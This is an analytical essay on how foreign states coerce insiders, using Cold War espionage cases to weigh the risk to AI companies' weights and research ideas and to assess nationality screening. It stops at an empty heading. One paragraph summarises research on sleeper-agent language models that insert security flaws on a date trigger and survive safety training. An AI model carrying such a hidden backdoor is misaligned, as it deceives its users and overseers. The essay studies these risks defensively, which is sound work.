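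A genuine volunteer may still lose faith, as Fuchs said he had when he stopped meeting his courier. She may also act on her own judgement. Hall passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union because he feared an American monopoly, and a researcher with the same fear about AI might stop helping once her chosen country had caught up, or give the same files to a third country. A handler who tried to forbid this could threaten her only with exposure.

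Even so, ideological conviction can last a long time. John Cairncross was one of the Cambridge Five, a group of British spies whom The Cipher Brief's *A Cold War Spy Dossier Revealed* describes as ideologically motivated. He confessed in 1964 to spying for the Soviet Union from 1936 to 1951 (Markson, 2025, *The civil servant who spied for the Soviet Union for 15 years*). Those fifteen years are about twice the length of the best-known blackmail case.

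Even a committed officer may offer to change sides in return for freedom. Konon Molody, a KGB officer who posed as a Canadian businessman and ran a spy ring in Britain, received a 25-year sentence in 1961. The Phnom Penh Post reports that in prison interviews he offered to become a double agent in return for his release. He may not have meant it, and an experienced intelligence service would have suspected this.

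### John Vassall

John Vassall was a clerk to the naval attaché at the British embassy in Moscow. *The Scandalous Case of John Vassall* (Dunton, 2019) draws largely on Vassall's autobiography and official files. Vassall was gay at a time when British law made sex between men a crime. After he arrived in 1954, a Polish employee of the embassy who worked for Soviet intelligence introduced him to a circle of friendly Russians. They took him to dinner at a hotel, probably drugged his wine, and photographed him in bed with several men.

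In March 1955 Soviet officers showed him the photographs. They threatened to send them to his family, the embassy and the press, and said they could also stop him from leaving the country and put him on trial. He refused to sign a confession but agreed to meet the officers again.

He complied gradually. At first the officers wanted only a chat every three weeks about whom he liked at the embassy, and they spent about eight months persuading him before he gave them documents. When he went home in 1956 he hoped the trouble was over, but he kept the first appointment in London. He kept spying until his arrest in September 1962, except for one long pause that the KGB ordered after British police broke up Molody's ring. The Soviet police could not arrest him in London, but the photographs were as dangerous to him there as in Moscow.

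His effort was uneven. In one of his jobs at the Admiralty, which ran the navy, he could easily have reached a lot more secret material "had he been a more adventurous spy", according to the official inquiry under Lord Radcliffe. One would expect this of a man doing the minimum. But in his last weeks, while standing in as personal assistant to the head of his section, he took papers much more important than the ones he normally handled. He may have become bolder with practice, or the KGB may have pressed him harder.

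Vassall mostly handed over documents and film, so the KGB did not have to rely much on his word, and Dunton reports no sign that he falsified anything. He also kept the secret, thinking the ambassador too cold to approach. MI5 caught him only after it received information in 1962, apparently from a KGB defector. When the police arrested him, he immediately told them where he had hidden his cameras and film, and he confessed that night.

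It is hard to say how much of this the threat explains. The KGB gave him money from Christmas 1955, which he said he was afraid to refuse. He later rented a flat for £500 a year on a salary of about £700, though he seems to have mentioned an inheritance. The judge who sentenced him to 18 years named "pure, selfish greed" as one compelling reason for what he did. His handlers also listened sympathetically when he talked about being gay, and one assured him that his information served the cause of peace. The National Archives' *Spies, social climbers and suspicious stories from the files of MI5* describes a prison interview in 1971 in which he still greatly admired one of his KGB controllers and valued being "understood" by him. Dunton finds his account of his misery convincing, and he could have been miserable and still admired the controller. He began spying because he was blackmailed, and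 by the end money and affection were probably helping to keep him doing it.

Vassall is a fairly close match for a pressured employee abroad. He worked unsupervised inside the organisation he was betraying, and for six years he lived in a country where his handlers could not arrest him. But the KGB held a secret over him that his own government would have punished, so it was risky for him to seek protection from the people who might have provided it. An engineer pressured through her father has no such secret, so an officer would normally have a weaker hold on her than the KGB had on Vassall.

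### The German agents Britain turned

Some of MI5's double agents, like Garbo, were on Britain's side from the start. Others landed by parachute or boat in the autumn of 1940, and MI5 pressured them to work for Britain by offering it as a way to save their lives. Britain executed some of the men it could not use, including one who broke his ankle on landing in January 1941 and whose arrest too many people knew about.

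MI5 supervised these men so closely that it did not have to trust them very far. Masterman describes what a single parachutist might need: a case officer, a wireless operator to monitor him and perhaps send his messages, at least two guards, and a housekeeper. No message went to Germany without written approval. Whatever he felt, an agent had little chance to lie to MI5 or warn the Germans.

Two friends who had trained together for the Germans show how differently coerced men can turn out. Summer landed on 6 September 1940, and MI5 caught him within hours. He told his interrogators about the friend who would follow him, partly because they promised to spare the friend's life. He then worked under guard and tried to kill himself. In January 1941, when only one guard was in the house, he half-strangled the man, apologised, tied him up and rode off on a motorcycle with a canoe strapped to it,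 apparently hoping to paddle to the Continent. The motorcycle broke down, but if he had reached Germany, he could have exposed every other agent he knew of.

Tate, the friend, also gave in under interrogation, but he sent messages for Britain from October 1940 until the day before Hamburg fell in May 1945. The Germans valued him enough to award him the Iron Cross. In the last months of the war his false reports of minefields led them to close 3,600 square miles of sea to their own submarines. By then he was living in comparative freedom and working as a photographer.

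Masterman attributes the difference between Summer and Tate largely to handling. After Summer's escape, MI5 insisted that one officer be responsible for each agent and watch his moods closely, and it tried to win agents over to the British cause. Tate's record supports this approach, but the two men may simply have had different characters.

MI5 seems to have wanted agents to be truly willing before it let them work unsupervised. Eddie Chapman, a British criminal whom the Germans had trained as a saboteur, struck his interrogators as someone who "genuinely means to work for the British". MI5's *Eddie Chapman* describes how the service faked an attack on an aircraft factory for him in January 1943 to prepare for sending him back into Germany, where it could not guard him.

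The parachutists were in a very different position from an engineer in another country. Begoum notes that complete physical control is rare in peacetime and that services normally achieve it only over agents captured in war. An MSS officer cannot post guards in an engineer's home in California or approve her messages before she sends them. He comes closest to that level of control when she visits China, but loses it when she leaves. Success with Tate is therefore weak evidence about whether threats work at a distance.

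### Humam al-Balawi

Jordan tried to control a coerced agent at a distance, with disastrous results. Humam al-Balawi was a Jordanian doctor who wrote for extremist websites under a false name. Jordan's General Intelligence Department arrested him in January 2009, hoping to use him to penetrate al-Qaeda, according to Brookings' *The remarkable case of the triple agent and the bombing in Khost*. NBC Connecticut, citing a Jordanian and a former American official, reports that officers questioned him for three days, threatened to jail him and end his medical career, and hinted that they could make trouble for his family. They offered to clear his record if he went to Pakistan and infiltrated militant groups.

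Counterterrorism officials told reporters that Jordanian intelligence thought it had persuaded him to support American efforts against al-Qaeda (Taipei Times, 2010). He went to Pakistan and sent back excellent material, including video of himself with a senior al-Qaeda leader, which won the CIA's interest, according to WHYY's *The CIA's deadly gamble*.

On 30 December 2009 CIA staff gathered to meet al-Balawi at their base at Khost in Afghanistan. He set off a bomb hidden under his clothes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Book review* (2011), it killed seven CIA officers, a Jordanian intelligence officer, an Afghan driver and al-Balawi himself.

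Al-Balawi had complied, he had made a great effort, and some of what he said was true. These are the things a handler can most easily check. Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, wrote afterwards that al-Balawi had supplied information "that we could verify independently", in an article quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *CIA director defends agency after Afghanistan suicide blast*. But nobody had established whose side he was on, and Panetta later said that al-Balawi "had not rejected his terrorist roots" (Deccan Herald (2010)).

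The Christian Science Monitor's *CIA ignored Jordanian intelligence before suicide bombing in Khost, Afghanistan* reports that the CIA received a warning about the bomber three weeks before the attack. An internal CIA task force concluded that he was "not fully vetted". The CIA's journal, reviewing Joby Warrick's book *The Triple Agent* (2011), repeats three explanations for the lapse: the agency was busy with two wars, an allied service had recruited him, and political leaders were eager for a blow against al-Qaeda.

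The Khost case falls short of proving that coerced agents turn on their handlers, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Al-Balawi already supported al-Qaeda when the Jordanians arrested him, and he might have done the same if they had offered money and never mentioned prison. His case does show that three days of threats and promises did not change a committed man's beliefs, and that he could convincingly pretend they had.

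His motives were very different from those of a pressured engineer, who probably feels no loyalty to an enemy of the state that threatens her, let alone a wish to kill anyone. Their situations are more similar, because Jordan threatened him at home, where it could carry out its threats, and then sent him somewhere it could not watch him. An officer who threatens an engineer during a family visit and lets her fly back to San Francisco cannot watch her there either. She is far more likely to call a lawyer or the FBI than to turn to violence.

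### Checking what a source delivers

A careful handler assumes that any source might be lying and tests the information they provide. Begoum treats testing as continuous and lists lie-detector sessions, checks on the people an agent mentions, surveillance, and technical study of documents and equipment. The handler's judgement of the agent also depends on whether the agent has told everything, can bear the strain, has the opponent's trust, and communicates only through channels the service controls.

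A handler can test the material itself mainly by comparing it with facts he already knows, comparing it with a second source, or having experts try it out. The Soviet Union did the last two with the American plutonium bomb. Fuchs and Hall each supplied the design, and the match gave Soviet officials more confidence that it would work and that the FBI had not invented it. Although both spies were believers, Soviet scientists still checked the data laboriously, because the men in charge had reason to think they would be executed if the first test failed. The historian Michael Gordin doubts that the spies' reports saved the Soviet Union any time after all this checking, but thinks they certainly reduced its uncertainty.

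Comparing two sources works only if an opponent does not control both. If American counterintelligence had known about Fuchs and Hall and fed them the same false design, their matching reports would have made the Soviet Union more confident in that design.

The value of a test also depends on how suspicious the handler was to begin with. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that the opponent secretly controls 10% of volunteers and 40% of coerced insiders. A handler gives each source a test that 95% of genuine sources pass. Half of the controlled ones pass too, since an opponent can let them hand over some real secrets. For 1,000 sources of each kind:

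| | Volunteers | Coerced insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 900 | 600 |
| Controlled by the opponent | 100 | 400 |
| Genuine and pass | 855 | 570 |
| Controlled and pass | 50 | 200 |
| Chance that a source who passes is genuine | 855 ÷ 905, about 94% | 570 ÷ 770, about 74% |

After each has passed one test, the handler should still think there is roughly a one in four chance that the coerced insider is working against him, compared with about one in eighteen for the volunteer. She would have to pass four such tests before he could trust her as much as a volunteer who has passed one. The chance that she is not working against him would then be 95%.

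That assumes each test is an independent chance to catch a controlled source. But an opponent who has prepared a source for one test has often prepared her for the next. If every controlled source who passed the first test would also pass the second, the handler would learn nothing from the second pass, and his confidence in the coerced insider would stay at about 73%. Al-Balawi's handlers faced something like this, since each piece of true information he gave them was further evidence of his access, but not of what he meant to do with it.

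A failed test would cut the chance that the source is genuine to about 47% for the volunteer and 13% for the coerced insider. A handler who knew these odds would drop the coerced insider after one failure, and some of the people he dropped would be honest sources who had made a mistake.

"Genuine" in this example means only that the opponent does not control the source. A genuine coerced insider may still bring old files or leave out the important one. How much this matters depends on what she delivers. Engineers can run stolen code and see within hours whether it works, but they may need months to check advice about which experiments are worth trying.

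#### Handlers who do not want to know

Checks also fail because the person doing them wants the source to be reliable. In the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service, any member could recruit and run an agent, and an officer's prestige (and presumably his income) depended on the agent's reputation. When someone in Berlin doubted a report, the agent's own officer became his chief defender. The British once made glaring mistakes on purpose in running a double agent, so that the Germans would identify him and trust their other agents more, but the Germans continued to believe in him.

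The Germans also kept trusting agents whose reports proved wrong. MI5 had several agents report preparations for an invasion of Norway that never came, and expected to lose them. The Germans instead concluded that the British had changed their plans or had fooled an honest agent.

The Abwehr also had almost nothing independent to compare the reports with, and it thought the men sending them were volunteers or loyal recruits. It used one British-controlled agent to vouch for, pay or equip the next. It made false identity papers from details that one of MI5's agents had sent, so the British could easily recognise its new arrivals. British codebreakers, however, could read many of the Abwehr's messages. *A Pioneering Experiment* (2014) explains that these intercepts helped Britain to find German agents in the first place, and Masterman adds that secret sources showed the British that Berlin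 believed what the double agents sent. The British therefore had an independent check on the men they had coerced.

An MSS officer running a coerced engineer would face similar temptations. If his superiors reward him for having a source inside a leading AI company, he has little reason to investigate if her files are always slightly out of date.

### How good the evidence is

Nearly everything in this account comes from individual cases and the judgement of people who ran agents. Masterman and Begoum knew the work well, and they agree that unwilling agents are worse. But they were writing mainly about double agents, whose job is to deceive a former employer, not insiders who copy technology. Masterman also said the system he described had benefited from extraordinary good luck, and he regretted that MI5 never had time to try some promising agents.

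The cases are also a poor guide to how coerced insiders usually behave, because of how they became famous. Vassall is known because a defector led MI5 to him, and al-Balawi because he killed people.

A proper comparison would need coerced and willing insiders with similar access and tasks, and equally competent handlers. Hempel's survey comes closest, because it covered many informants of one service in one district. But the informants may not have answered the Stasi candidly, and the officers who graded their work had an interest in the grades.

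On this evidence, a coerced insider probably does less for a handler than a volunteer with the same access, and is more willing to change sides if offered a safe way out for herself or her family. Nobody can reliably measure either difference. Even if pressured employees are less reliable, they can still do a company harm. Vassall photographed secrets for years while claiming to hate it. The answer to the fifth question also depends partly on the company. Charlie had a government willing to use and protect him, while Vassall believed, with some reason, that he had nobody to tell.

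## What a coerced insider could take from an AI company

The value of an unwilling insider depends heavily on the task. Vassall photographed papers for the KGB, and he would have been far less useful if it had wanted him to train Soviet naval officers. An AI company holds several kinds of secrets, and taking them requires very different amounts of cooperation from the insider.

An official with leverage over an engineer at an AI company might want one copy of a file, regular reports on the company's research, an explanation of a particular method, or her help in teaching his country's engineers to do what she does.

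| What the state wants | Goodwill required | How the recipient can check it | What a reluctant person can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of a model's weights | Little, since she acts once | Run the model | Very little, because tests would probably expose a weaker model |
| Regular reports | Moderate, since she keeps choosing what to pass on | Compare them with other sources and later events | Anything the handler does not know she saw |
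| A research idea | Moderate | Try it in experiments, which cost money and time | The detail that makes it work, or the news that it failed |
| Skill and judgement | A great deal, over months or years | Watch whether the pupils can eventually work alone | Almost anything |

Nobody has measured these differences, so the ranking is a judgement based on what each task involves. It suggests that threats would work best for obtaining model weights and worst for getting an insider to teach.

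### Why weights are a special case

A model's weights are the result of very expensive training. In a report on securing model weights, the American research institute RAND (2024) estimated that a thief who had them would need only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the layout of its network, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights. The computing power cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens for a model whose training had reportedly cost $78 million.

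The recipient can test a stolen model by loading it and giving it problems to solve, so he does not have to trust the engineer who took it. If her company sells access to the same model, he can also ask the public version the same questions and compare the answers. An engineer who gave him an older model would soon be found out, and she probably knows this. Once he has a working copy, her loyalty no longer matters, because he will still have the model even if she confesses to the FBI the next morning.

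However, running a model reveals only the behaviour that the tests bring out. "Sleeper Agents", a paper from Anthropic, describes models trained to insert security flaws into the code they wrote when the year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A company that knew about a theft in advance could in principle let the thief take a model with a similar hidden fault. A frightened engineer acting alone would struggle to prepare one, so the main risk to the recipient is that her employer has found out.

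Weights also lose value as newer models appear. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), cites research on language models from 2012 to 2023 which found that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, someone could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the computing power its makers used. A state that wanted to stay level with the leading companies would therefore need a copy of newer weights every year or so, and the engineer would risk capture each time.

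A stolen model's age matters less if the state wants it for a particular job. A model that can find flaws in other countries' software can still do so after a better model comes out, though defenders may use the better model to fix the flaws first. The state could also run its copy without the company's restrictions or monitoring, which no paying customer can do.

### Reports and research ideas

A research idea can stay useful longer than any one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that stole this method before its publication could have improved every model it trained afterwards. The theft would not have given it a working model, and it would still have needed computing power, data and capable engineers to use the method. Some ideas give an advantage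 for only a few weeks before other developers discover them, though others may stay valuable for years.

An idea is harder to check than a set of weights because the recipient has to build something with it. If the result is poor, the recipient cannot easily tell whether the engineer lied, left out a step or misremembered, or whether its own staff made a mistake. The engineer can also be unhelpful without falsifying any technical details. Suppose, for illustration, that her colleagues have tried ten new training methods and found that three work, and that the recipient would have to spend $2 million to test each one. A willing insider names the three, and the recipient spends $6 million confirming them. A reluctant one describes all ten and says she does not know how the trials went. The recipient then spends $20 million testing them all and cannot prove that she knew which ones worked.

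Knowing which experiments failed can be valuable to a rival. DeepSeek put the computing cost of its V3 model's final training run at $5.6 million, a figure that it said excluded earlier research and trial experiments. An insider who told a rival which experiments to skip could save it part of that additional cost, but she would have to volunteer the information.

Regular reports similarly let a reluctant insider withhold information. If her company releases a product she never mentioned, she can say she was not on that team. This excuse is more believable if the company strictly divides up its work. But a handler with good engineers can make such excuses harder by asking precise questions.

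### The German specialists

Skill and judgement are even harder to extract from someone who does not want to share them. The Soviet Union tried to do so on a large scale after the Second World War. According to Mick's *Serving Two Dictators*, it moved roughly 3,000 German experts to its laboratories and factories between 1945 and 1947, in fields from rockets and nuclear science to optics and aviation. Most had already joined Soviet-run laboratories in occupied Germany, but few had intended to leave the country. On the night of 21 October 1946, the Soviet authorities put about 2,300 of them on trains with their families.

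The rocket specialists had been useful to the Soviets in Germany. Their leader, Helmut Gröttrup, wrote the Soviets a detailed report on the German army's rocket research and took charge of hundreds of Germans redrawing the V-2 missile's plans and restarting its production, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*. RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow* says the joint work was meant to train Soviet staff, many of them recently released from labour camps.

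After the deportation, many of the rocket specialists lived on Gorodomlya, an island in a lake north-west of Moscow. RussianSpaceWeb reports that the Soviet armaments ministry had created a branch of its rocket institute there to employ the Germans while keeping them away from the institute's main work. According to Mick, the Germans designed rockets, but the authorities let only Soviet engineers make them.

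*Memorandum of D. F. Ustinov to L. P. Beria* (Ustinov, 1951), a top-secret report by the armaments minister, is the best contemporary summary of what the specialists produced. In 1947 they restored the V-2's technical documents, helped assemble ten of the missiles from German parts, and gave "considerable help" with flight tests that autumn. Over the next two years they designed new rockets with ranges of up to 3,000 kilometres. The institute did not continue with the 1949 designs, which Ustinov considered unwieldy and full of unsolved problems. By 1951 the group was mainly building simulators and measuring instruments. Ustinov concluded that it no longer gave substantial help, although Soviet designers had used some of its work.

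This record fits the table fairly well. The Germans helped most when the task was to reproduce an existing machine, which Soviet engineers could check by firing it. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that even with their help, this work took far longer than the Soviets had hoped. The group's admirers credit it with more and point out that later Soviet rockets used cone-shaped bodies like those it had proposed in 1949. They also suspect that both sides in the Cold War had political reasons to play down its contribution.

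#### Unwilling or out of date

Ustinov blamed the decline on the specialists' long separation from modern science. Mick agrees that their knowledge became outdated, but finds that many of them also stopped trying. Some on Gorodomlya began to limit their creative work in 1947 and 1948. Closer supervision largely solved the problem of missed targets, but it could not make the specialists produce ideas. After 1949 many leading scientists refused new responsibilities, and most of the others did what their jobs required and suggested nothing new.

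The specialists had good reason to do unimpressive work, because the most useful were in effect held the longest. At first many believed that success would get them sent home, but when they finished a project, the authorities gave them extra money and a new target. Gröttrup and most of his group later refused to work on an anti-aircraft system. The specialists who agreed to work on it got home several years after the last of those who had been less keen.

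Soviet officials could not tell how much of the decline was deliberate. Mick observes that nobody can know whether a scientist who has stopped being creative is unwilling or unable. An official who wants an AI researcher's sense of which experiments are promising would face the same problem, because he could not tell whether mediocre advice was her best judgement.

### The prison design bureaus

The Soviet Union also forced its own engineers to work, with better results. During Stalin's purges, the secret police arrested many specialists and put them in guarded design bureaus called *sharashki*. Lateral Magazine's *Science in the Sharashki* describes the alternative facing a group of scientists awaiting sentence in Moscow's Lubyanka prison in late 1937, who could expect exile to Siberia at best.

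The prisoners designed some of the country's most important wartime aircraft. Vladimir Petlyakov's team developed what became the Pe-2 bomber, and Andrei Tupolev's team developed the Tu-2. Leon Theremin, an inventor who had worked in the same system, designed a listening device that needed no power supply of its own. In 1945 the Soviets hid it in a carved wooden seal that they gave to the American embassy in Moscow, where the device remained undiscovered until 1952.

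In *Unknown Pages of Scientists 'Courts Special Design Offices*, Shevyrin studies wartime camp design bureaus in the Molotov region, near the Urals. He concludes that the prisoners remained creative despite false accusations, harsh interrogation and years of captivity, and produced important defence inventions for the country. This is strong evidence that some people can do original work under compulsion.

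Tupolev's case is much weaker evidence that compulsion was worth it for the state. He was already a leading aircraft designer when the police arrested him, so he might well have produced as much or more if he had stayed free. David-Fox (2016), in *From Bounded to Juxtapositional*, summarises work by the historian Asif Siddiqi on the illusion that forced labour cost nothing. This belief even led the secret police to arrest people, such as geologists for the mines, because their professions were useful, although each arrest took someone away from a job they were already doing.

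Several things could explain why the prisoners did better than the Germans:

- The authorities let the prisoners work on current military problems but kept the Germans away from them.
- Many of the prisoners wanted their country to win the war, whereas the Germans were working for a former enemy.
- Good work could lead to freedom. The authorities released Petlyakov in 1940 and Tupolev in 1941, while the Germans learned that good work led to more work.

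The two groups also had different tasks and resources, so the comparison cannot show which explanation matters most. It does suggest that officials get more out of people they coerce when they can credibly promise to stop coercing them.

### Where reluctance protects an AI company

The cases of the Germans and the prisoners probably overstate how much skill a state could extract from a coerced insider who stays in her job. Both groups worked openly for the state that held them, all day, beside colleagues who could question them. An engineer in California who secretly advises a foreign official has a few spare hours, good reason to keep every conversation short, and little reason to believe that one more answer will end the pressure.

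She has an advantage over the Germans because her knowledge stays current while she works at the company, but the state cannot watch her there. If the state brought her home, it could supervise her closely, but her knowledge would start to go out of date.

The argument that coerced insiders are unreliable is therefore strongest for tacit knowledge and also applies, less strongly, to research ideas and regular reports. It mostly does not apply to weights or to much of a company's code, though the recipient's engineers may struggle to adapt the code to different machines. Design documents like the ones Linwei Ding took from Google fall in between, because a competent reader can judge whether a design makes sense but has to build the system to be sure it works.

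The recipient's own expertise also matters. A country with few AI engineers would need a patient teacher, and a reluctant one could easily waste its time. Chinese companies already train advanced models, so their engineers could spot gaps in a document and fill many of them without help. They can also draw on published research and distillation. An insider's reluctance therefore protects her employer less against these companies than the history of the German specialists might suggest.

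### What companies do about insiders

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, including extortion, bribery and planting job candidates. The experts disagreed about many of the threats but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

RAND's report sets out five levels of security, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last. Level 2 should defeat most professional hackers looking for easy targets, but it does not cover insiders, whom the report calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Protection against insiders starts at level 3, where fewer people can reach the weights and those who can must use software that makes copying difficult. Level 3 also requires more than one person's approval for sensitive actions and a programme to detect insider threats.

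Level 3 may not be enough against a coerced insider. RAND puts insiders in the same class as criminal groups with budgets of up to $1 million because it assumes that insiders have good access but few resources. An engineer directed by a foreign intelligence service has the same access and may also be able to use its technicians and money. Her case is closer to the state operations that level 4 is designed to stop. RAND describes these as equivalent to about 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million.

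One of the level 4 measures is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. Because weights are so large, a one-terabyte model would take nearly four months to copy at 100 kilobytes a second, which gives the company time to notice. The limit would not stop an engineer from taking a new training method, because the engineer could copy out a three-kilobyte description in a fraction of a second or simply remember it.

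To address that second problem, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, some of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The experts consistently ranked human intelligence, meaning espionage through people, as the most serious kind of threat to research ideas. The main defence the paper proposes is compartmentalisation, or giving each person only the information her work requires. This is an informal habit at the second of the paper's five security levels and becomes a formal system at the third, which also adds screening of new employees and software that looks for unusual behaviour. Because compartmentalisation limits what an insider can hand over, it works equally well whether she acts out of patriotism, for personal gain or out of fear for her family.

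The strictest level includes travel restrictions, a ban on remote work on protected ideas, and living quarters on site. A company with these measures would look a little like Gorodomlya, although its staff could resign. The experts disagreed about whether the measures are worth the harm to productivity and to the organisation's culture. The German specialists' experience suggests that researchers who can no longer mix with others in their field may also gradually fall behind it.

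Companies have published less about insiders than RAND has. In October 2023 OpenAI promised to keep investing in "insider threat safeguards" for its unreleased weights, in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted which employees could learn about new algorithms and products, added fingerprint checks, and kept some of its technology on computers cut off from outside networks.

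Anthropic was more specific about what its protections would not cover. In May 2025 it announced stronger security for its most capable model, including limits on the flow of data out of the systems that hold the model's weights and a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. Shortly before, it had revised its safety policy so that this standard did not have to stop "sophisticated insiders" or "state-compromised insiders". An engineer acting under a foreign government's threats would belong to the second group, so Anthropic was not promising that the controls would stop her, though they might.

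No such control can remove what an employee has already learned. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that former employees may not recognise which parts of their knowledge are company secrets. A state could therefore wait to pressure an engineer until she changes jobs, when her old employer can no longer see what she does and much of what she knows is still fresh.

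## Nationality screening and ways to protect people under pressure

Limits on access and copying apply to every employee, whatever passport they hold. Some officials and commentators would go further and keep citizens of certain countries, above all China, away from sensitive work. For AI companies, the argument runs like this:

1. Some governments can put pressure on their citizens, even those living abroad.
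2. AI companies employ many of these citizens.
3. An employer cannot see from outside who is under pressure.
4. Employers should therefore limit access by nationality.

The 2024 opinion article in The Cipher Brief draws a similar conclusion from China's intelligence law. It expresses doubt that Western governments can tell which people the Communist Party has ordered to spy, and argues that the only prudent response is "to treat all PRC citizens and companies as potential intelligence collectors".

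China can put pressure on its citizens abroad, though more through their relatives, travel and property than through Article 7, whose reach abroad is unsettled. AI companies employ many people from China. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers who had papers accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of those working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. Both counts are based on where researchers took their first degree, so they do not show how many are still Chinese citizens.

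Employers can sometimes find out that an employee is under pressure. A company cannot see an official threaten an engineer's father, but it can see unusual copying, and the engineer can report the threat if she trusts the company enough.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would also require that nationality be a good enough guide to who is under pressure, and that no measure with fewer drawbacks would protect the company as well. A person's nationality often doesn't show how much leverage a foreign government has over them. Chinese officials have little to threaten a Chinese citizen with if his whole family lives in Toronto, but they have a lot to threaten an American with if his parents have retired to Shanghai. A screen based on passports would reject the Chinese citizen and pass the American. It would also miss Americans who sell or volunteer secrets.

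At the House hearing in June 2026, the former intelligence official David Shedd testified that China's campaign had been "instrumental in propelling China's rapid economic and military rise", according to Magnier. Critics at the hearing warned against sweeping measures but agreed that the United States must curb the theft of secrets.

American law already uses nationality in one narrow area, export controls. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States, the law treats this as an export to the employee's country, and the company may need a licence. Permanent residents and refugees are exempt. Outside such rules, federal law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export checks had discriminated against non-citizens with the right to work. An AI company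 that barred every Chinese-born employee from its best models would therefore take a serious legal risk.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In March 2026 the US Defense Department used a version of the screening argument against a whole company when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from certain defence work. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The company sued over the designation.

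In court, the department contended that Anthropic's employment of foreign nationals was a security risk. It reportedly referred to staff from China, who might have to comply with the National Intelligence Law. This argument did not include an allegation that any of them had done so.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, replied in a sworn declaration that Anthropic personnel go through the same government vetting as anyone seeking access to classified information, according to the technology website AIChief. That is a good answer for staff who work on classified projects, but the vetting cannot cover every foreign employee because the US government normally grants security clearances only to citizens.

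Anthropic won the first ruling on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one of two designations (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She found that the government's case rested on a four-page memo and that the only factor unique to Anthropic was "trust", which the department said it had lost because of the company's public criticism. She also noted that the department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Foreign staff are unlikely to have set Anthropic apart, since its American competitors employ them too.

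On 25 September, a different court voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on a separate law. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority said the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that openly enforcing restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers.

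On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request. The reported reasons for both rulings concern Claude's restrictions and the dispute over them, so neither ruling is good authority for or against nationality screening.

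### How many innocent people a screen would flag

Coerced insiders are probably rare, which makes them hard to find even with a good test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foreign state has coerced five of a company's 10,000 employees, and that a screen catches 80% of the coerced employees and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Coerced | Not coerced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | about 500 | about 504 |
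| Not flagged | 1 | about 9,495 | about 9,496 |
| Total | 5 | 9,995 | 10,000 |

Only about one flagged employee in 126 is under pressure. Screening by nationality alone would do worse. If 2,000 of the employees were citizens of the state in question, including four of the five coerced people, restricting all 2,000 would catch the same four and wrongly restrict 1,996 others.

Defenders of screening can reply that one theft might be costly enough to justify many false alarms. Suppose each coerced insider has a 10% chance of carrying out a theft that would cost the company $500 million. Stopping four of them saves an expected $200 million. That would justify the 500 false alarms if each cost less than $400,000, and the 1,996 restrictions if each cost less than about $100,000.

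This is a serious reply, but whether it succeeds depends on what the company does with the people a screen flags. A second check on a large download costs almost nothing. Taking a senior researcher off the company's main project could easily cost more than $100,000, especially if she leaves for a competitor. But if a restriction is cheap, the company can apply it to everybody, which would also cover the fifth coerced insider and anyone who wanted to sell the files.

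Screening may also discourage people from reporting threats. Suppose that three of the five coerced employees would tell a company they trusted, leaving two hidden. If screening frightened two of those three into silence, four would be hidden, and the screen would have to catch half of them to bring the number back to two. A screen that caught 80% would still help on this count, but one based on passports and family histories is unlikely to catch that many.

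### Qian Xuesen

The best-known example of the harm suspicion can do is the case of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who moved to the United States in 1935. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the American military during the Second World War. He applied for American citizenship in 1949, but the next year the government withdrew his security clearance because the FBI believed he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied.

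When Qian then tried to leave for China, American officials stopped him and restricted his movements for five years. They let him go in 1955, during negotiations over Americans whom China was holding. Dan Kimball, a former secretary of the navy, called his expulsion "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Qian then led China's missile programme, which fired its first Chinese-built ballistic missile in 1960 and one with a nuclear warhead in 1966.

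Qian's case does not show what China would have achieved without him, because Soviet advisers gave China a missile to copy and many other engineers worked on the programme. The suspicion against him was about politics as well as nationality. But he brought China the tacit knowledge that is hardest to get from a coerced insider, and he spent decades passing it on to younger engineers. The Soviet Union never got that from the German rocket specialists it deported.

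### Prosecutions of Chinese and Chinese American defendants

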